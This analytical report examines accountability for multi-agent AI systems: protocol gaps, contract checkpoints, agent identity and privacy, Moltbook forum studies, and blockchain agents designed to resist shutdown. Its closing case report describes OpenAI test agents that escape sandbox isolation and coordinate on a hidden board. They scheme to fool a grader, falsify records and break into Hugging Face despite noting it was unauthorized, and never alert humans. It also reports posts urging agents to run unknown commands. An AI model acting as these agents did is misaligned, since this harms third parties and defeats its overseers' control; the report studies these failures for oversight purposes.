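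Engineers at the data company Eon found two further gaps in A2A when they used it in their own product, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The protocol has no standard place to identify the user asking a question, though the right answer to a question about customers could depend on that user's role and region. The engineers put the user's identity into a field meant for tracking a conversation, which worked only because Eon controlled the agents on both sides. Answers also lacked enough information about their sources for a second person to check them, so the engineers wrote an extension to add it.

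Identity is harder to establish when agents pass a task on more than once. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose credentials a request carries when it reaches the final system. The kettle supplier would need to know whether C was ordering for its own company, the broker or the shop, and how much the shop had authorized.

| Part of the record | What A2A 1.0 offers | What the owners have to add |
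|---|---|---|
| Identifier tied to a responsible party | Optional provider name and optional card signature | A check on who stands behind the agent |
| Delegated authority | Ways to log in to another agent | A statement of who is asking and within what limits |
| Signed messages | Signatures for cards only | Signatures on requests and results |
| Hash-linked log | Task numbers and lists of tasks | The log and its hashes |
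| Copies held by several parties | Messages that each side can save | An agreement on what to keep and where to send the hashes |

The task lists added in version 1.0 could help an investigator. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains that previously, a company that lost a task's number could not find the task again. But the agent that did the work supplies the list, so its owner could leave something out.

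Adoption of the A2A protocol is uneven. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory of online services, lists 421 providers that publish a card, and 258 of them follow version 1.0. Rijo found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol. Even if every card were signed, the cards would therefore cover only some of the agents that another company's agent might meet.

### Maat and its central checkpoint

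Records mainly help after a loss, but Maat, the commercial program whose false alarms made some simulated workflows worse, checks each handoff before the next agent acts on it. It compares the handoff with a contract of fixed rules, such as spending limits and approved suppliers, without using a language model to decide. In one demonstration by Elina, a pricing agent applied a 40% discount when the contract allowed 10%, and Maat stopped the invoice.

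Maat would also stop C's order for £5,000. B's unrecorded message would make no difference, because Maat checks the order only against the contract. Maat would not stop an order for £3,000 from an unreliable supplier unless the contract excluded that supplier. In Elina's tests, Maat stopped work 94 times. Of these stops, 45 prevented a deliberately inserted defect and 13 caught a real one.

The version of Maat that Elina tested needs a central program, called the conductor, which holds the registered plan and the rules. Simple checks, such as whether a required field is missing, can run beside each agent, but checks against a contract go to the conductor. The conductor does not assign work, so it is not an orchestrator, but whoever controls it can decide which handoffs go ahead.

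A shared checkpoint can also spread its own faults. Of the 35 false alarms, 22 happened because Maat carried over information about failures from earlier runs and became too strict in later ones. On a network with several owners, one company's faulty agent might then cause the checkpoint to block another company's correct work.

Several conductors could in principle replace the single one. Maat always gives the same verdict for the same handoff, contract, software version and settings, so each owner could run a copy and compare results. Elina did not test this, and the owners would have to agree on one contract and update it together. The conductor's internal workings are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot reproduce all its decisions and would have to trust its operator about some of them.

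### Market rules, reputation and audits

Contracts and receipts cover individual jobs, but in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for whole populations of agents. They argue that very general abilities could first appear in a group of specialised agents, none of which has them alone, so testing each agent separately would miss the danger. They would have agents trade inside controlled markets with limited connections to the outside world. Market rules would shape what agents gain from their behaviour, reputation would affect who deals with them, and auditors could examine the transactions.

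This could suit groups without an orchestrator because nobody has to direct the agents' work. In the kettle example, the market might require C's owner to deposit £2,000 before C could accept an order, and pay the deposit to the shop after the overspending. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a related use of deposits, which would let anyone who proves that a log is false claim money from its owner. That would give outsiders a reason to check records that might otherwise go unread. It would not help with omitted events, because an omission leaves no false entry for an outsider to disprove.

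Reputation, like expulsion from a marketplace, has little effect on an owner who can start again with a new agent. Agents with the same owner can also give each other good ratings. Both problems are easier to control when the market links every agent to a verified person or company and applies the rating to that party. The quality of a network's checks on who is behind each account therefore matters as much as its rating system, including on open networks such as Moltbook, a social site for agents.

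A bad rating also does not compensate someone who has already suffered a loss. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that visibility, reputation and preventive rules are useful, but that legal compensation requires a reliable way to trace the harmful action to a specific person or company. The system proposed by Tomašev and colleagues could include a way to do this, but it is still a proposal. The closest evidence for its parts comes from separate tests of logs and checks, not from a working market of agents with different owners.

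### The privacy cost

If every agent has to show who owns it, every website and company it deals with learns who the owner is. They could combine their records to follow a person's purchases, searches and business plans. He et al. argue that online platforms have repeatedly used such knowledge to gain power over the people who disclosed it. This privacy objection is stronger for agents than for ordinary browsing, since an agent may contact hundreds of services for a task that its owner would have done using a few.

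A record-keeping system can keep the content of its records secret until someone needs it. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the details of each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events can receive three keys and read only those details. But a court that obtains the key for a whole group of events can read all of them. Some information, including the time of each action and the tool the agent used, stays unencrypted and may be enough to reveal a pattern.

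Hashing a name or amount does not always hide it, because anyone can hash likely values and check whether one matches the log. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend mixing a secret key into the hashes of such identifiers. Deletion is also difficult, because a log that exposes missing entries cannot simply drop one when a person asks. The owner can instead destroy the key that decrypts the details, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would satisfy European privacy law.

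Another approach is to make agents traceable without telling businesses who owns them. According to He and colleagues, China has built a national system for this purpose. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once and gives a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number without the name. The Center links this number to the public keys of the person's agents. Businesses see only proof that an agent belongs to a verified person. To find out who that is, a legal authority has to obtain the reference number from the Center and then the matching name from the ministry.

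This design protects people from companies much better than from the state. The two agencies are separate but belong to the same government, and no technical barrier stops an authority from combining their records. The Center can also link all of one person's agents to each other without knowing the person's name. Three of the paper's four authors work for state bodies involved in the system. The paper was written before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and contains no measurements from use, so the control it claims over who can trace an agent has not been shown in practice.

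The system also has gaps in accountability. Registration is voluntary, so it covers only agents whose owners want to use services that require it. A registered owner may be a front for someone else. An agent can share its key with helper agents it starts, and the record then identifies the owner but not the agent that made the mistake.

He and colleagues compare this design with two others. The first is a digital wallet of the kind the European Union is introducing, which lets people decide what to reveal in each transaction, but an owner who reveals nothing cannot be traced. In the second, several parties each hold part of a cryptographic key, and tracing someone is mathematically impossible unless enough of them cooperate. This gives the strongest protection against abuse, but it is harder to run on a national scale, and the government would probably appoint the parties.

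They advise choosing according to whether companies or the state pose the greater threat, and not giving a state the power to trace agents where courts cannot restrain it. They expect countries with strong courts to refuse tracing requests from countries without them. If the shop and C's owner were in two such countries, complete and correct receipts could still end in an identifier that nobody would match to a name.

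Recording less is the simplest way to reduce the loss of privacy. An owner can identify an agent once per session, at every request or in every message. More frequent identification makes it easier to trace actions, but also to track people. The kettle receipts cover only handoffs and orders, which keeps the rest of the agents' conversation private but also means they don't record B's message in the shared document.

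## Observations of open agent networks

On an open network, agents that belong to different people interact without a shared, tamper-evident record of who did what. The largest example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, which media around the world reported. Researchers who examined the posts found signs that people had prompted or scripted many of the most striking ones. But they could rarely prove who was behind a particular post, because outsiders can see what an account posted but not why it did so.

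### Who controlled what

Moltbook resembles Reddit, with accounts that post, comment and vote in thousands of topic groups, but people are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it, and Meta bought it in March 2026. Most participants ran OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and sends text to a language model that the owner chooses. In a cycle known as the heartbeat, it checks Moltbook at set intervals and decides whether to post.

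*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that owners shape their agents through text files that set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes one rule file that tells an agent to avoid controversial opinions and ignore instructions in other agents' posts. Someone reading the agent's posts would not see this file.

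Agents also use skills, which are add-ons containing instructions that anyone can write and share. Moltbook supplied a skill with instructions on how often to check the site and suggested topics to post about. Other skills were dangerous. 10a Labs found posts urging agents to install untrusted skills, run unknown commands on their owners' computers, or send their model traffic through a stranger's server, which could then read all of it. The researchers did not measure whether any agents complied.

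| Party | What it could see | Whom it could identify | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Posts and private messages on the site | The X account that claimed an agent | An agent's account, or the whole site |
| Owner | Their own agent's instructions, memory and actions | Their own agent | Their own agent |
| Model provider | Text the agent sent to the model | The customer paying for the model | Its own service, though the owner could switch to another |
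| Author of a skill | Whatever a malicious skill sent back | Usually nobody | Only the skill |

Moltbook could ban an agent from its forum, but the agent would keep running on its owner's computer, perhaps with access to their email and files. Only the agent's owner could both see its instructions and shut it down completely.

### The test for agents

At first, Moltbook had no way to check that a poster was an agent. Anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz found about 1.5 million of these keys in the site's database, which was open to the public. The database also showed that roughly 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in early February and reset every key.

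That month Moltbook added a test for posters, a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text with a short time limit. A language model can read the text much faster than a person can. But someone can write a post by hand and have a script send the puzzle to a model, so passing the test shows only that the poster has access to a model. A real agent can also fail the test. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), Moltbook briefly suspended an account called eudaemon_0 for failing it and later reinstated the account. Over 11 days eudaemon_0 had averaged a comment every two and a half minutes, and had posted some comments of more than 500 characters within thousandths of a second of each other.

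Moltbook requires a person to claim each agent through an account on X. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, found an X name on the profiles of 97% of the roughly 182,000 agents in their data. When they looked up 1,494 of these names in August 2026, 86% led to a live account, and the rest had been renamed, deleted or suspended. Even a live account may not show its owner's real name. Many more agents had no verified owner. In June 2026, the site listed 2.9 million registered agents but described only 206,839 as human-verified.

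Some forums let agents post without naming an owner. According to the front page of one, 1F916, which the writer Howard Rheingold (2026) quoted in August, the forum has no accounts, an agent's only identity is a cryptographic key, and nothing prevents people from posting by hand.

### How much the agents did alone

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate agents acting alone from agents that people were prompting. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give a score above 1.

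The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first 14 days. Li could score only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, which excluded 82% of all agents. Of the scored agents, Li classified the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were in between.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that agents acting alone post regularly. However, an agent can wake up on schedule and choose not to post. If it posted at random on half of its heartbeats, its score would be about 0.7, and it would need to post on at least three quarters of them to count as autonomous. A person's spam script running on a timer, however, could count as autonomous. The agents in Li's autonomous group typically posted 11.3 times a day, although Moltbook's instructions allowed only six check-ins a day, which suggests that many were not following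 the standard heartbeat.

Li's main evidence for the method comes from the February shutdown. Because Moltbook had reset the keys, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after, and attributes the rise to heartbeat agents returning first. The two explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown does little to confirm the method. It is safer to read the 54.8% as the share of active accounts that posted irregularly.

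Owners' accounts give more direct evidence. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners, of whom 50 had changed their agent's setup and 35 did so at least once a week. About half had given the agent their own material. In separate interviews, one owner described using an agent to promote his professional platform, and the agent said of the arrangement, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." Another owner set no narrow task because he wanted to see what the agent would do without him.

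Both owners might say that their agents acted alone, but one had decided his agent's purpose in advance. Owners who answered the survey may also have been more involved than most, because the researchers invited only those whose agents wrote distinctive posts. Moltbook does not record whether a person drafted or edited a post, so outsiders cannot calculate how many posts people wrote themselves.

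### A few people behind many accounts

A small number of accounts produced much of the activity. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 426 a day. Li found four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one person's script was running them. However, their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, which is less consistent with a single operator.

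Li reports that the four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, but this figure counts only the comments collected up to that point. Their known comments make up only 3.4% of the about 3.86 million that agents posted during the 14 days. Their true share could be higher if they also wrote comments that Li did not collect.

Spam could be even more concentrated. 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and judged 18.3% of them harmful, mostly because of manipulative language. Only 1.5% were explicitly malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal keys. On 31 January, before Moltbook introduced its puzzle, two accounts that probably had the same operator produced 7,179 spam posts, equal to about 17% of the harmful total. Of these, 4,999 appeared within a minute.

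*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66.1%, as coordinated fake accounts. An agent needed to show only one warning sign to be flagged, and nearly all the flags came from posts less than a second apart or from repeated text. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed 94% of them. But rapid posting and repeated text are better evidence of automation than of coordination, because a single agent that kept posting the same greeting would also be flagged. Only 27 agents showed synchronised posting, the sign that points most directly to a shared operator.

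Li's 54.8% and the 66.1% both seem to show that people were behind most accounts, but the second figure does not confirm the first because the methods differ. Li treats irregular timing as a sign of a person prompting an agent, whereas the other method looks for bursts too fast for a person to have prompted.

Researchers also disagree about which posts to exclude. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) covers 2.13 million posts from the first seven weeks and excludes 21% of them, mostly from automated channels for creating cryptocurrency tokens. A study that kept the excluded posts would find the forum more repetitive, even if the agents' conversations were the same.

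### Whether the collective behaviour was real

Li looked for the origin of six themes that had attracted attention, by finding the first post that mentioned each one and comparing how common the theme was before and after the shutdown:

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Mainly human |
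| "Crustafarianism", a lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Mainly human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Mainly human |
| Hostility to humanity | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Mainly human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's own skill |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six themes clearly started with an autonomous agent, but the evidence that people started four of them is weaker than it looks. All six became less common after the shutdown, including the one Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, so a decline does not show that people had been keeping a theme going. The first post to use a word is also not necessarily the one that other agents copied.

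10a Labs traced 5,295 posts containing the slogan "No more humans" to the same two spam accounts, so one person with a script probably produced what looked like thousands of agents sharing a hostility to humanity. Some of the viral material did not come from the forum. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several famous screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

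The agents also interacted less than the volume of comments suggests. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of widely used templates. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which used data up to the end of July, also found that exchanges were mostly one-way, with less back-and-forth than on Reddit.

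It is uncertain how much less often agents return connections than people do. Li found that agents returned only 1.1% of connections, against 20% to 30% in human networks, while Holtz found that they returned 19.7%. The two used different periods and samples, and Li's sample contained only 11.6% of the comments. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity were distributed among agents much as they are among people online. This is weak evidence of a real society, since Holtz points out that such patterns are not specific to human social networks.

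In laboratory experiments, groups of agents settled on shared conventions without anyone telling them to. Moltbook's population apparently did not develop shared norms, according to Lai and colleagues' summary of *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). That paper assumes no people are in the interaction loop, so its findings could mean either that the agents failed to influence each other or that their owners kept changing their instructions.

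Agents can also sound alike without coordinating. Lai and colleagues measured how much the meaning of an account's posts varied within a week, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and Moltbook agents 0.49, and the agents' posts became less varied over their first weeks. An observer who saw thousands of agents making the same point could easily mistake the similarity for coordination.

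### What outsiders could not see

Public posts on Moltbook do not include owners' prompts, private messages or agents' activity on other services. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) therefore concludes that Moltbook provides only limited evidence of how far agents make their own decisions.

Even the public record is incomplete. Lai and colleagues combined three collections of Moltbook data, and 65% of the posts and comments appeared in only one of them. The combined data contained about 92% of the posts that Moltbook's counter had recorded by early June, but only 58% of the comments. Some of the missing material was spam or deleted posts, which an investigator might need. Moltbook also restricted access to its data after 10 February.

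The most informative figure about ownership, that 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agents, became public only because the database was insecure. Securing the database protected users but also stopped outsiders from checking how many agents each person owned. Meta can presumably count them, but others could not confirm any figure it gave.

Moltbook was still running in late 2026 but had become quieter. Judging by the count in *Do AI Agents Gossip?* and the site's own counter, it received about 43,000 posts a day in its first seven weeks and about 14,000 a day over the next twelve. OpenClaw now belongs to a foundation, which released version 2.0 in August. Owners of that version still have to turn on the sandbox that isolates untrusted code from the rest of their computer.

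### Blockchain agents and their hidden points of control

Someone could close the Moltbook site, but other developers advertise agents that supposedly nobody can shut down. The makers of one, Navir, describe it as "not hosted, owned, or controlled by any single entity" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence*). Navir pays for its servers with income from a cryptocurrency token and restarts on another machine when one fails. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes such agents as gaining "self-sovereignty" by owning the private keys to their wallets.

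*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval, but that administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. Running several copies protects Navir if one machine fails, but anyone who held the keys to the wallet that pays for them could stop funding them all.

Sealed hardware makes an agent harder to control, but whoever owns the machine can still turn it off. Some agents also have a planned way for people to regain control. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) reports that the developers of an agent called tee_hee_he sealed its wallet and X credentials inside an Intel chip so that they couldn't act as the agent during the run, but included a timed release that would let them recover the credentials later.

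Spore.fun, whose agents issue tokens and create successors, shows how claims of independence can hide human control. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that even the deployer of Spore.fun's agents can't unilaterally control or terminate them. Yet *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) names Marvin Tong of Phala Network as Spore.fun's developer, and the agents run on Phala's own cloud service. People who hold an agent's tokens vote on the characteristics and purpose of its successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* says that nobody can stop sovereign agents, but also that the person who launches one holds the owner keys, sets its objective and collects the profits.

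These statements are compatible only if "control" has a narrow meaning. The person who launches an agent may be unable to read its private keys or halt it alone, while still choosing its goal and profiting from it. The following table shows who could withdraw something that such an agent needs. It is based on how these agents work, not on actual shutdowns:

| What the agent needs | Who could withdraw it | How the agent might continue |
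|---|---|---|
| A language model | The model provider | Use another provider or an open-weight model |
| A computer | The machine's owner or the hosting network | Restart elsewhere, if it has a backup and money |
| Control of its wallet | Anyone else who holds the keys | Keep the only keys in sealed hardware |
| A social media account | The social media company | Use another service |
| Income from its token | Buyers | Spend its savings |

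Hu and Rong treat independence as a matter of degree, depending on how well each of these layers resists interference. Truth Terminal, an agent created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and supporters launched a token that was briefly worth $1 billion. But the agent attracted this money through a social media account that the company running the service could have closed. An agent that ran an open-weight model on machines in several countries and held keys that only it could use would be much harder to stop, because many parties would have to act together.

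Few agents seem able to sustain and extend their own operation without people. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes such systems as a near-term possibility and discusses the remaining technical barriers. People had launched more than 17,000 agents on the Virtuals platform by September 2025, but in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), developers described most of them as basic connections to other software. A public blockchain shows every transaction an agent's wallet makes, but outsiders cannot audit individual agents' settings, so they often cannot tell whether the model or a person chose a trade.

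Registration does not prove that an agent exists. The blockchain registry ERC-8004 received more than 170,000 agent registrations in its first few months. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file listing at least one address where others could reach a service. For the rest, an overseer could not tell from the registry whether an agent was running or which machine to switch off.

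## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a case report

On an open network, an overseer may not know who owns an agent or which machine it runs on. OpenAI had neither problem in July 2026, because it owned the agents, the machines and the records. Even so, about 1,200 of its agents organised themselves on a message board that no person had set up, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until a week after the intrusion ended.

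Two reports dated 26 August 2026 reconstruct these events. OpenAI's technical report focuses on the breach and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, focuses on what the agents did and wrote.

### How isolated agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve secret text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and put each in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet or to other agents. But all the agents installed software from the same internal store, which did not keep its users' activity separate.

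Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the required way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 discovered it could write to the store. Seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it left a note asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before PHASEONE10841's first note, apparently without its knowledge, so agents had the same idea at least twice in one day.

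Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They assumed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained through the specified flaw, so they did not submit these answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool the grader. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

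This search led to the intrusion. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might help and asked the board for a way in. The next day another agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, that agent obtained internal files from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon other agents could run their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

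Some agents also developed ways to conceal their actions by falsifying their records. METR found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all of them were small tests. The agents' written reasoning was mostly about deceiving the automatic grader and security checks, and rarely about hiding from people.

### Requests, findings and conventions

METR sorted the board's contents by type:

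| Type of message | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and holds | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about 5% of these messages were coordination, which suggests that the agents mostly asked for help and shared what they found. The true share of coordination is probably higher, because the sorting relied largely on the first word of each message and could miss an assignment in a message that began like a reply.

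Conventions arose as the agents ran into practical problems. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox and announced it, but no agent used it. Five hours later, a different agent facing a list of messages too long to manage invented the mailbox again and told others how to use it, and this time the idea spread. Seven minutes after another mailbox appeared, one agent created its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

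Agents also used a few words to coordinate shared work. They wrote HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to object to a proposal and STOP to call for an end to some activity. They called the agent in charge of a file or task its "owner". In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and agreed to hold its own changes.

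Nothing enforced these rules. Another agent announced a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent. A third issued a HOLD and later found that someone had overwritten the shared files anyway.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. There was no registry of keys, so matching signatures showed only that two messages came from the same key holder. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

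The conventions helped agents do things that none could have done alone, but the group never achieved its main aim. METR found no evidence that the agents had a general method of fooling the grader by 13 July, and it could not determine how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. For example, agents wrongly predicted when their sandboxes would next reset and told others to prepare.

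### A leader without full control

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent joined with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings so that the new agent could continue the research. The new agent became the leading coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July.

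Agents often divided an assignment and passed parts of it on, so the coordinator's influence extended beyond the messages it sent. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters to find agents that would risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. The best candidates had little budget left or had already seen their answer in a way they expected the grader to reject. One agent was reluctant to give up a large remaining budget, but others urged it to go ahead. It concluded, "Sacrifice rational," reasoning that it had little left to gain.

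Judging by the figures, the agents seem to have been organized more loosely than the sprawling hierarchy with a "boss" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes. Unlike an orchestrator, the "boss" coordinator sent only a minority of the assignments, and neither report describes it as able to halt another agent. It also did not lead the intrusion. PHASEONE10841 had prompted the search for credentials, and hundreds of agents changed course after someone posted a breakthrough. Other agents then became coordinators and divided the attack into "lanes".

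A group can therefore have leaders and still have no central controller. An overseer needs to know whether the work would stop if the leaders did. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs but does not know why. By early that day, all 11 agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the intrusion had stopped.

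Activity on the board fell sharply, but many ordinary agents had stopped too, so the fall does not show that the group depended on its leaders. About 23 hours later the remaining agents downloaded the four private repositories, and on 13 July another agent became an important coordinator. Halting only the leaders would probably not have ended the intrusion.

### What OpenAI saw, and when

Oversight can fail at four points. People may not see the problem, or may see it without understanding how serious it is. Those who understand it may lack the authority to intervene, and those with the authority may not act. The record from May to July contains several of these failures:

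| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did | Where oversight failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes in the store during training | No response on record | Seeing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed the notes and some of the internet access | After seeing, but the exact point is unclear |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that stopping was not required | Action, and possibly understanding or authority |
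| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it went down | Took the store offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the known flaw | Understanding |
| 7 July | Started new ExploitGym runs | Approved the restart | Understanding |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response on record | Seeing |
| 19 July | Gained deeper access to OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and began stopping ExploitGym runs | Understanding, since nobody had yet made the link to Hugging Face |
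| 20 July | Runs were ending | Found the link and told Hugging Face | None, but a week late |

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and wrote the first note, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing such notes until an internal team did about two weeks later. It also does not say in its report whom the team told or whether anyone considered stopping the training.

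The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, was the best chance to prevent it. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly found that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the run continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI's report for including no employee's reasoning. Without it, it is unclear whether the on-call staff thought the activity was harmless or doubted that they could stop an important test. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or end activity in such cases, which suggests that authority was part of the problem.

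The outage of 4 July led to a much stronger response. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store, so they revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the store, which erased the board. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have kept the tests closed, did not realise that it existed or understand what it meant that agents were communicating.

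After the tests resumed on 7 July, new agents found another flaw in the store, reached the internet within hours, and had a new board by the following afternoon. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available, so replacing the store did not remove what the model had learned.

OpenAI's report records no alert during the intrusion, although the agents' messages were in the store throughout. Someone reading the messages might still not have understood them, because they were terse and full of abbreviations. METR found them hard to interpret without the surrounding context.

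OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company could design the test with hindsight. It also addresses only detection, which was not the only failure. The June alert had reached people who could understand much of it, and they let the run continue.

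Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert led responders to ExploitGym again, but they still saw no connection to the breach. They found the connection on 20 July, when Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

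Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees, conceding that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

A failure of authority may also have occurred before any of these dates. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 September about two employees who wrote to executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the employees, executives added no security measures and replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously. Their warning concerned monitoring in general and did not mention a message board. If their account is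 right, the employees saw a weakness they had no power to fix, and the executives who could have fixed it gave priority to releasing the models on time.

### Why the agents joined

Agents on the board joined the intrusion quickly. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part. METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons. For 97 agents, one reason was to learn about the grader or gain access to it, and for 89, one was to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

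Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged the same limit but set it aside: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents weighed the limit against an unsolvable task and the example of the others, and they usually chose to continue the attack.

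Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to use a compromised account to email the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed, although both were working in a sandbox that agents had broken into.

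The agents had, in effect, asked each other what was allowed. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others concluded, without looking, that they had no way to do it. OpenAI could have given the agents an obvious way to report problems, but it is uncertain how many would have used it, since so few considered reporting.

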